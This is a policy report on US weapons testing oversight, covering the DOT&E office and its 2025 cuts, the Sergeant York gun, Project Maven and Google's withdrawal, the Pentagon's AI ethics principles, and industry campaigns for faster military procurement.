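Krings's first major case was the Sergeant York, an armored vehicle with two 40-millimeter guns. The Army wanted it to travel with tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army's existing gun, the Vulcan, had a short range, and its gunner had to find targets by eye. Soviet helicopters could hide behind trees, rise to fire a missile at a tank and drop out of sight, which left a gun crew only seconds to respond.

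The Army tried to save time by using existing parts. Ford Aerospace, a subsidiary of the car company, mounted Swedish guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter on the hull of an old M48 tank. Ford and the Army presented this as a quick, low-risk way to get a modern weapon. Ford beat General Dynamics for the contract in 1981, and the Army began ordering production vehicles in 1982, before full operational testing.

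Each part had worked well elsewhere, but that was weak evidence they would work together. On the ground, for example, the radar had to pick out a hovering helicopter from the trees and hills around it, which is a different task from finding aircraft in open sky.

Two stories about the gun are better known than its test results. In one, a prototype at a 1982 demonstration swung its guns toward the stand where officers were sitting. Journalists treated this as proof that the weapon was dangerous, but Ford blamed water that got into the electronics when the vehicle was washed. In the other, the radar locked on to a latrine fan. Ford wanted reporters to call it a building fan, and accounts differ on whether the system ranked it as a serious target. A radar designed to detect movement can pick up any spinning fan, so the story proves little by itself. Both incidents came before the 1985 tests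 that decided the gun's future.

Those tests had two parts. At Fort Hunter Liggett in California, helicopters and jets made mock attacks on armored units that the guns were protecting, and instruments recorded who would have hit whom. At White Sands in New Mexico, crews fired live ammunition at drones. Testers needed evidence from both because the mock attacks involved pilots who were trying to survive, but crews could not safely fire real shells at them.

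Krings reported that the Sergeant York improved on the Vulcan in some respects. However, it did not adequately protect troops in the mock battles, and it was out of order too often to be suitable for combat.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun on August 27, 1985. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion by then, and the Army had planned to buy 618 vehicles for more than $4 billion in total. Weinberger concluded that the gun offered too little improvement to justify the remaining cost, partly because newer Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond its range. A weapon can meet every contract requirement and still be inadequate if the enemy's weapons improve while the company is building it.

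Krings was only partly responsible for the cancellation. Journalists and members of Congress had criticized the gun for years, and Weinberger had held back further orders until the tests were over. Krings gave Weinberger an official finding from outside the Army, which had an interest in defending its own program.

The letter from Warren and Norcross lists the Sergeant York's test failures among the scandals that led Congress to create the testing office. The gun was already controversial when Congress created the office in 1983, but the tests that led to the gun's cancellation took place in 1985, so they are better evidence of what the office could do than of why Congress wanted it.

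### What protects the testers, and what the law asks of contractors

Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives DOT&E the power to approve test plans and report directly to Congress, and it also protects the director from pressure. The president must choose the director without regard to party and must tell Congress the reasons for removing a director. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. They can see any Pentagon records the director considers necessary and send observers to any operational test. Since 1994, the law has stated that the director can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval.

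But the director cannot stop a weapon program. Even if the director reports that the weapon does not work, the Secretary can order full production once Congress has received the report. The law also makes each program pay for its own tests, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want fewer tests.

The U.S. Code keeps a weapon's maker from helping to conduct its operational test, except where the company's staff will also support the weapon in combat. It restricts contractors in two other ways:

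- A contractor that helped develop, produce or test the weapon may not help decide what data the testers collect or how they judge performance. Since 1992 the law has exempted contractors whose only role was testing for the government.
- The director may not hire a company for advice on testing a weapon that it helped develop, produce or test. The director can waive this rule in writing after taking steps to ensure impartial advice, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

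The exception for combat support makes sense. If a company's technicians will repair a radar in wartime, a test without them would be unrealistic. But the exception could matter more for AI, because a military that relies on a company's engineers to keep software running in the field could also let them take part in the test.

The ban on helping to conduct tests covers only major programs. The director can treat a smaller program as a major one and then approve its test plan, but the law does not clearly extend the ban to such a program. Companies can also still run their own trials, criticize the government's tests in public and lobby against them.

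### The cuts of May 2025

The Defense Department memo Hegseth signed on May 27, 2025 limited DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended contractor support within seven days. These contractors were analysts who helped the government judge weapons, not the companies that made the weapons.

Published figures for the size of the cut differ because they start from different totals. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 staff, including 82 civilians, and cited a defense official who said the cut was more than half. Warren and Norcross put the reduction at about 74% of the staff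 and almost 80% of the budget.

The office later regained some posts. The table shows the number of authorized civilian posts in each area, using figures GAO published in June 2026.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
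| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first column adds up to 89 posts rather than 126. The other 37 probably belonged to two directorates that, as Military Times reported, the reorganization eliminated. One had handled policy and emerging technologies. Cyber and space recovered much faster than land warfare, which had the most posts before the cuts and the fewest of any warfare area afterward.

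Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, had managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and when its contract work stopped, the staff had trouble getting that data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

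Besides losing staff, the office lost its deputy director positions, which Hegseth's order eliminated. The deputies had held a civilian grade roughly equal to a two-star general, which helped them in disputes with the officers who ran weapons programs. Lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' duties alongside their own work.

GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but concluded that it also made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. GAO did not identify a weapon where this had already happened, but because fewer people are looking for faults, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

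The oversight list also shrank. POGO counted a drop from 251 programs to 152, which differs from GAO's yearly figures. The office issues these lists irregularly, so counts from different dates may differ. Some programs left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had canceled them.

In a change that recalls why the office was created, the Army's new rifle, the XM7, no longer gets independent oversight of its operational testing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The office still oversees the rifle's live-fire testing, which examines how much damage a weapon can do or survive. That is useful, but a rifle with deadly ammunition can still jam in a tired soldier's hands, and operational testing is meant to catch that kind of failure.

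### The case that testing oversight causes delay

In his memo, Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review, which had found that redundant and nonessential work, beyond what the law required, was slowing the delivery of weapons. He also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Salaries for fewer than 100 posts would account for only a small part of that, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending.

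The argument about speed is a serious one, because troops who wait two years for a better weapon must use a worse one in the meantime, and some may die as a result. After Weinberger canceled the Sergeant York, the Army kept the Vulcan, which Krings had found inferior to the canceled gun in some respects. Testers may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a faulty weapon that reaches troops but seldom for a good one that arrives late.

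The services have their own test organizations, so some of DOT&E's work overlaps with theirs. Written approval of a test plan also works better for a vehicle that will stay much the same for years than for software that changes every month. Strong evidence that a single version is reliable takes hundreds of trials, and fully reviewing every update could leave troops permanently using old software.

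Supporters of the office reply that late testing causes more delay than early testing. A defense official told CNN reporter Natasha Bertrand that it is much cheaper and faster to find problems early (Bertrand, in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*). The Army's experience with the Sergeant York supports this, because ordering production vehicles before the full test saved no time. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed any savings from the cuts.

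Much of this disagreement depends on how long programs wait for DOT&E itself, as opposed to how long they spend fixing faults that tests uncover. Hegseth's memo does not include a figure for that wait, which is the only part of the delay that cutting the office can shorten. If fixing faults causes most of the delay, having fewer testers will make a program look faster but leave troops to find the faults.

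The Pentagon also had a way to speed up testing without reducing scrutiny. In December 2025, GAO advised it to test earlier and in shorter cycles, as part of 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet carried out any of them. A smaller DOT&E will find GAO's testing advice harder to follow, since testers who already cover too many programs have little time to join new ones early.

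### Congress objects, and the reports go offline

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" in 2025. The defense authorization act for 2026 then required the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and called for funds to hire outside research centers.

These rules are hard to enforce because they do not set a number of staff. An older provision already entitled the director to "sufficient" staff, and Hegseth could claim that 30 civilians met that standard. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected its testing work. By May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

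The office has continued to criticize weapons. In March 2026 it said that tests of Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic missile, had not produced enough data to judge whether the missile would be effective in combat (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile*, 2026).

On July 30 of that year, the office removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relayed a Bloomberg story. Readers now need a military access card to enter the collection.

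A defense official explained the decision by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, since many harmless facts can reveal something important when combined, and AI makes combining them much easier. But the old reports had been public for years, so any government that wanted copies could already have them. On August 17 POGO could still open many of the files at their old addresses, and it has posted links to them.

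The removal may also be illegal. One law requires the director to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and free of handling restrictions. Congress removed a clause in 2021 that would have ended these reports in January 2026, and added the ban on handling restrictions in 2022. POGO points to another law, which requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress.

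The Pentagon has kept these reports off its public website before. Thomas Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work." Back then, however, anyone could still ask for a printed copy. Christie wanted the reports back online because they helped hold weapons programs accountable.

Contractors benefit when bad results are harder to find, whether or not they asked for the change. A company can keep advertising a weapon's successes, while journalists, voters and rival companies have less evidence to check its claims against. Members of Congress still receive the reports, but outside experts can no longer help them as easily.

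### Did companies ask for the cuts?

Suspicion has centered on Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. Bertrand reports that DOT&E put Golden Dome on its oversight list at the end of April 2025. This was not unusual, because the testing law has covered missile defense by name since 2017. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked the office for a meeting. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome. Hegseth signed the order about a month after the listing.

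One defense official told Bertrand that the administration was worried about what independent testers might find. Reed said the cuts appeared retaliatory. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the cuts were connected to Golden Dome and said they were meant to remove duplicated work. The Pentagon later acknowledged to Warren that DOGE had been involved in its internal review.

Musk therefore had a financial interest in the outcome, and his team took part in the review. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not establish that SpaceX asked for the cuts or that Musk sought them. DOGE was cutting staff across the government, including at agencies with no connection to missile defense, so it did not need a special reason to look at a testing office. DOGE's representatives seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work, and they gave no sign that they planned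 to shrink it.

There is even less evidence about other companies. Hegseth's memo, GAO's review, Bertrand's reporting and the letter from Warren and Norcross do not identify any company that requested a smaller office. In their letter, Warren and Norcross ask Hegseth whether industry representatives helped choose which programs the office stopped overseeing, and request the representatives' names. Toh and Ayoub find that industry leaders are gaining a larger role in policy on testing and oversight, but they do not trace this decision to a company.

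Executives had called for faster military buying before 2025. The cuts fit that general demand, but so would hiring more testers to reduce programs' waiting time. Without a specific request from a company, the 2025 cuts do not count as a case of public advocacy changing a safety norm.

Companies may have lobbied in private, or may not have needed to because Hegseth already wanted the same thing. Some may even have preferred a strong testing office. If a new company's drone outperforms a prime contractor's, the new company benefits when an independent tester confirms it, since military buyers have good reason to distrust the company's own figures.

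## Project Maven and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, 2017 to 2025

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify people and objects in footage from drones and satellites. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's involvement, and Google gave up the work. An advisory board of technology executives and academics then drafted ethical principles for military AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. During the same period, the board's chairman, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, also led a national commission that urged the military to adopt AI faster.

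### What Google supplied

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017. He wrote in its founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), that the Pentagon needed to do much more with AI and "move much faster." The project was to start with $70 million, according to *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017).

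The military had millions of hours of video and too few people to watch it. Project Maven's first task was to recognize 38 classes of objects, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, according to a 2017 Department of Defense news report. Such software learns from images that people have labeled, then marks likely matches in new footage. In a demonstration covered in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who later led the project, said that analysts who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things, and that AI could direct their attention.

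Google provided object-recognition software that was already open source and available to its cloud customers. In 2018, 9to5Google reported the company's statement that the military would use the software only on unclassified data, to flag images for people to review.

Directive 3000.09 did not cover such a tool, because software that marks a truck in a video does not attack it, though the mark could be an early step toward an attack. Pentagon officials stressed that the software would only reduce analysts' workload, but acknowledged that the larger aim was to help the military do its job better, which sometimes means finding and killing people, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019). Google could therefore describe the software accurately without answering its employees' objection, which concerned how much responsibility a supplier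 has for what happens several steps later.

### The protest and Google's decision

In April 2018 *The New York Times* published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that more than 3,000 employees had reportedly signed. The number of signatures later passed 4,000. The employees asked Google to cancel its work on Project Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology."

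The employees argued that a company cannot hand moral responsibility for its technology to others. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Some people defended the project by pointing out that Microsoft and Amazon took part too. Global News reported that the signatories rejected this defense because they thought Google's history and influence set it apart.

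Google's leaders resisted at first. Some employees resigned, though accounts differ on how many. Defense One described a mass resignation, while Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, mentions several resignations. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

That month Pichai also published AI principles for the company. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had won their first demand but only part of their second. "Warfare technology" could include nearly anything that helps an army fight, whereas Google's ban covered weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It was debatable whether that ban covered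 software for sorting drone footage.

The employees opposed Google's official position, but their letter changed the company's usage policy, probably because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

### The work moves to other suppliers

Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir stepped in soon afterward and has remained the main industry partner, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Toh and Ayoub list Palantir among the original partners, so the Pentagon's replacement for Google was already involved in the project. Maven also continued after losing another supplier in January 2020, when Apple bought the AI company Xnor.ai and immediately ended its Maven work, as The Washington Times (2020) noted.

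Maven also took on more of the targeting process. Google's software had only flagged images, while Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and other data on shared maps. In his 2026 demonstration, Stanley, by then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, marked an object on the screen as a detection with a few clicks. He then moved it into a workflow, compared ways of striking it and selected one, all in the same system.

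| Date | Maven's growth |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work founds the project, with $70 million planned |
| 2023 | The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, takes over most of the image work |
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System, worth up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |
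| March 2026 | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg orders officials to make the system a program of record by the end of September |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 people use it, up from about 50,000 in January |

A program of record has its own long-term funding in the defense budget, so it is much more secure than a pilot project. Palantir said in 2024 that Maven had gained this status at the geospatial agency in 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Feinberg's order applied to the Maven Smart System, which every regional and functional command was already using by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to authorized personnel at every level (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

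Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards." He also let officials change the deadline for any step that would hinder delivery of the system to troops. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left security flaws, but did not identify any.

Stanley has presented the war with Iran as evidence of what Maven can do. He said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day, but the figure doesn't show how many targets the military identified correctly or how long anyone spent checking them.

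### The board drafts five principles

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles in 2018, after the Google protest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The board gives the Pentagon outside advice on technology. Schmidt had chaired it since 2016, and he was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, when the Pentagon adopted the principles, as Inside Defense reported.

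The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on its principles. Its *AI Principles* describes two public listening sessions, three expert roundtables, and advice from more than 100 people inside and outside the Pentagon, including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers, arms control activists and technology entrepreneurs. The public sent almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tried out the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise, in which participants applied them to realistic military scenarios.

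On October 31, 2019 it proposed five principles, for both combat and other uses:

- **Responsible.** People should exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops, deploys and uses AI, and for the outcomes.
- **Equitable.** The Pentagon should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- **Traceable.** Technical experts should understand how a system works and be able to audit its methods, data and design.
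- **Reliable.** Each system should have a clearly defined use, and the Pentagon should test its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable.** A system should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or an automatic control should be able to shut it off if it misbehaves.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020. The final list was almost identical to the board's, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. In one small change, the first principle no longer listed "outcomes" among the things for which people remain responsible.

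For the Army's hypothetical attack drone, the fourth principle would be the most useful. The Army would have to state where it planned to use the drone, and if that included a foggy coast, tests on a dry range would not be enough. But the board set no maximum failure rate, so a drone could count as reliable whether it picked the wrong target in one attack out of 100 or one out of 1,000.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that the principles were partly "ethics-washing" and objected that "appropriate" judgment could mean many things, PBS reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, answered that the wording was broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. His argument is stronger for rules about technical methods, which change quickly, than for rules about who must approve an attack. The language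 on judgment predated the board's principles, as Directive 3000.09 had called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012.

The board also made 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice. It wanted reliability benchmarks, better testing methods, a senior committee to oversee AI projects, and a way to sort uses of AI by risk. The Pentagon would then quickly adopt mature technology for low-risk uses and examine riskier ones more closely. The board wrote that it had not designed the principles to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities.

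### Winning back engineers as a motive

Officials said openly that they wanted to reassure technology companies and their staff. Josh Marcuse, executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, told Defense One in January 2019 that showing caution and testing rigorously would address many concerns of "partners and potential partners." Officials also hoped published principles would spare companies from telling the Pentagon one thing and their employees another. In a longer supporting document, the board listed stronger cooperation with universities and companies as one of four reasons for acting. Shanahan said in 2020 that the principles were already helping to regain the industry's support.

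There were reasons for the principles besides the protest. Marcuse said the request came from within the Pentagon, especially from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The Pentagon promised guiding principles in its 2018 AI strategy, and Congress used the defense act for 2019 to tell a senior official to develop ethical policies for AI. The board also wanted democracies to set international norms before authoritarian governments did. But the strategy and the act date from the same year as the protest, so they do not show that the Pentagon would have written principles without it.

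The Google employees' protest probably affected the timing of the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles more than their content. The board's 15-month study ended in October 2019, so it would have begun around July 2018, weeks after Google decided to leave Maven. But the employees had asked Google to stay out of warfare, and the board described how the military should use AI in war.

### The national commission and the case for speed

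Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on keeping the United States ahead in AI. Schmidt chaired it, and for part of that time also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, was vice chairman. Four of the other members were executives or senior scientists at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2022 the Pentagon chose the same four companies to share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

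In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI. It urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the computing systems, trained staff and buying methods to use AI throughout its work. It also wanted the Pentagon to improve its testing of AI and to keep testing systems after they entered service.

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that militaries could use such weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorized their use and engineers had designed and tested them properly. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, or that Russia and China would obey one. The one firm limit it proposed was that only humans should be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

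Faster adoption and better testing can be compatible, as GAO's advice to test earlier shows. But they conflict when a program is short of time or money, and neither the board nor the commission decided in advance which should take priority.

The commission had more success with Congress than most companies could expect. More than 100 of its recommendations became law in 2021 with support from both parties, helped by the draft legislation it supplied. That total is an imperfect measure of industry influence, because a minor reporting requirement counts the same as a large new program, Congress had set up the commission because it wanted proposals, and the members also included academics and former officials. Even so, executives whose companies sold AI and computing to the government helped write the advice, and much of it became law. The board's five principles remained department policy.

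Critics focused on Schmidt's investments. In 2022 CNBC reported that he and organizations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Ethics specialists saw a conflict of interest, since he could profit from the spending he recommended and his financial disclosures were not public. His spokesperson replied that he had complied with all the disclosure rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Complying with the rules does not address the objection that they let a chairman keep such investments out of public view. The investments do not show that his advice was insincere, however, because someone who believes in a technology is likely to invest in it as well as promote it.

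### Turning the principles into worksheets

The 2020 principles are not legally binding, but the Pentagon can write them into its policies and contracts. Its 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with the principles. In 2024 the Biden administration ordered testing and risk assessments for some other national security uses of AI. Toh and Ayoub point out that agencies can waive those requirements, for example if compliance would seriously hamper critical operations.

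The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys prototypes from commercial technology firms, made the most detailed attempt to apply the principles to companies. It published its guidelines in November 2021 after working with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A spokesperson told VentureBeat (2021) that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive".

The guidelines were worksheets for the planning, development and deployment stages. Suppliers and government managers had to explain, for instance, what harm a system could cause, how they would measure its performance and what they would do about errors. DIU estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, or longer for a risky project.

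Eleven suppliers tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes several problems:

- In a number of cases, a supplier's first answers were too short for officials to judge whether the project followed the guidelines.
- One supplier did not want to explain how it checked for bias, because it feared revealing secrets about its algorithm. DIU promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the measurements instead of the source code, which settled the matter.
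- Most suppliers that reached the deployment stage were slow or reluctant to explain how they ran and updated their models, unless DIU specifically required it.
- The Pentagon often lacked the people or tools to monitor a system in use and depended on suppliers to monitor themselves. Its customers rarely set aside money for this work.
- As far as DIU knew, nobody in the Pentagon had ever audited an AI system after deployment.

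According to Toh and Ayoub, the review found that contractors tend to leave out sensitive information and even basic details. In DIU's own, milder account, the short answers were first attempts and the dispute over secrecy ended in agreement. The evidence of weak monitoring is more serious. A supplier can expand a brief answer before deployment, but software may start to fail months later, when only the company that sold it is monitoring it. That company has a financial reason to overlook the problem, or at least to understate it.

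Some suppliers were unsure whether the guidelines were law. DIU told them the guidelines were recommendations, although a contract could require a company to follow them, usually by completing a worksheet that DIU accepted. DIU also wrote that a successful process meant a company had identified and documented the problems, not necessarily solved them, so a company could do everything DIU asked and still deliver a system with known faults.

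The worksheets still had some value. DIU reported that suppliers with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested using that grasp to choose between bidders. The evidence for this link is weak because it comes from only 11 suppliers and DIU published no figures. If the link is real, careful companies would have a commercial reason to support stricter questions, because their answers would help them win contracts.

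DIU removed the guidelines from its website in 2025. Toh and Ayoub could not tell whether DIU still follows them, and they do not link the removal to a request from any company. If officials have stopped using the worksheets, the Pentagon has lost a practical way to check whether suppliers follow its principles, although the principles remain official policy.

### Google drops its ban on weapons work

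In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, removing its promise not to develop AI for weapons and its limit on surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI laboratory, and senior vice president James Manyika defended the new version in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other goals. Google now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but no longer listed forbidden uses.

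The old ban had allowed Google a large military business, including its share of the 2022 cloud contract, and that business grew after Google dropped the ban. In July 2025 Google was one of four companies to win Pentagon awards worth up to $800 million in total for developing military uses of their AI models. By the end of the year, the Pentagon had launched a platform for its workforce that used Google's Gemini model. These deals do not prove that Google dropped the ban to win them, since it also faced rivals that already worked with the military and an administration that wanted AI suppliers to cooperate.

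Google could drop its promise without outside approval, so keeping it depended on the pressure that had produced it. That pressure had weakened by 2026, when more than 580 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Nolan concluded that the employees had little leverage over the company's new Pentagon contract.

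## The campaign for faster military buying, 2015 to 2026

While Google's employees were trying to keep their company out of weapons work, other technology companies were arguing that the Pentagon should buy more from them, and faster. Executives at Palantir and Anduril wrote the best-known essays and books. Investors, above all the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the campaign. By the end of 2025 the government had adopted much of what they asked for, although many officials had wanted the same things for years. The companies wrote a great deal about contracts and budgets but very little about who should decide whether a weapon is ready for combat.

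### Anduril's "arsenal of democracy"

In June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Anduril published an essay of about 7,000 words on how to reboot the "arsenal of democracy," President Franklin Roosevelt's 1940 phrase for an America that would arm Britain against Nazi Germany. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens gave a shorter version of the argument in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022). He blamed a system in which defense companies wait for detailed specifications and then charge the government for every hour they work. He wrote that such companies spend only 1 to 4% of their revenue on their own research, compared with 10 to 20% at large technology companies. He also cited a Pentagon official's 2018 estimate that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China took less than seven.

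Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) lists the full essay's recommendations. Anduril wanted the Pentagon to give large contracts to software companies, choose winners by how their products perform instead of by written proposals, and hold new competitions often. It also wanted companies to keep more of the rights to their data and software on small programs, and the government to have more control over large ones.

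Anduril had a reasonable argument on data rights, because a company that has paid for its own software may refuse to sell to a customer who insists on owning it. But DOT&E is least likely to oversee small programs, so a cheap drone could escape independent testing while its maker controls most of the evidence about how well it works.

Stephens came closest to discussing testing when he described how software companies release a basic version as quickly as possible and see where it fails. He expected deployment to become part of development, with companies constantly improving products already in use. This works well for a map or a maintenance schedule, where a user can report a mistake and wait for the next version, but an attack drone's mistake may be a strike on the wrong vehicle. Engineers could release early versions to a test range instead of a combat unit. Stephens did not argue against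 that, but he did not explain who would decide when a version was ready for combat.

In *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf (2023), asked Congress for "bake-offs" between finished products, with the winner always getting a substantial contract quickly. A bake-off is better evidence than a written proposal because the buyer can watch the product work, but it only ranks the entries. The best of three drones may still pick the wrong target too often, and a short competition is unlikely to include the hundreds of trials needed to find out. If a large order follows immediately, the Army will do most of its operational testing on a weapon it has already agreed to buy. The House faced a similar choice in 1959, when some members wanted to fund tests of the Bomarc B missile but wait to buy it.

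### Palantir's essay and books

Shyam Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, called defense innovation and procurement "broken" and attached his October 2024 essay, *The Defense Reformation*. He modeled its 18 theses on Martin Luther's protest against the Catholic Church. Sankar's main complaint is that the Pentagon is a monopsony, the only buyer in a market. He argues that companies with many customers have to keep improving, while those that sell only to the Pentagon learn to satisfy its rules.

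Sankar traces the trouble to a 1993 dinner where officials told defense executives that the end of the Cold War would force many of their companies to merge or close. He writes that the share of defense spending going to specialist defense companies has risen from 6% before the fall of the Berlin Wall to 86%. The figures describe a large change, but a note under his chart shows that they cover only major weapon systems, which leaves out much of what the Pentagon buys.

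Sankar's main requests were:

- Let several military programs compete to solve the same problem, and give the commands that fight wars some money of their own to spend.
- Stop using cost-plus contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee, for nearly everything except projects such as aircraft carriers.
- Allow officials to move money between projects within two months, when budgeting now takes about two years.
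- Stop writing long lists of requirements before anyone has built a product.
- Keep successful program leaders in their jobs for longer.
- Obey the existing law that favors commercial products, and stop government-funded research centers from copying what industry already sells.
- Give new companies faster access to security clearances and classified networks.

None of the 18 theses deals with operational testing, but some would affect it. Sankar writes that "the only requirement is winning" and that officials who validate requirements end up solving yesterday's problem. The Sergeant York gun partly supports him, since newer Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond its range whether or not it met its specifications. But testers still need a stated purpose for a weapon and an acceptable failure rate, because without them a company can describe almost any result as a success.

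Sankar also admires Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactors for more than 30 years. Rickover built and operated nuclear submarines and wrote many of the safety standards he enforced, so he sometimes had to send letters to himself. Sankar sees this as an example of the value of putting one capable person in charge. But the arrangement depends heavily on that person, and under a less careful leader it would lack the kind of outside check that Congress created DOT&E to provide.

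In an interview for Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024), Sankar accepted that Congress has a real oversight job and asked how to balance it with the freedom that new projects need. He suggested that Congress could fund a whole category, such as defenses against drones, and let officials change products within it. He gave SpaceX as an example of what commercial companies can achieve, and spoke of its Starship rocket carrying cargo to orbit for $10 to $20 a kilogram. In his own essay, he labels that figure an estimate. He could have made the point without a forecast, because SpaceX's earlier rockets had already cut launch costs sharply.

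Sankar and his Palantir colleague Madeline Hart expanded the argument in their 2026 book *Mobilize: How to Reboot the American Industrial Base and Stop World War III*. According to *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant*, a favorable review in the Washington Free Beacon, they tell the history of American weapons through unconventional people who fought the bureaucracy. One is Andrew Higgins, whose landing craft carried Allied troops ashore on D-Day. The Navy had at first dismissed his design.

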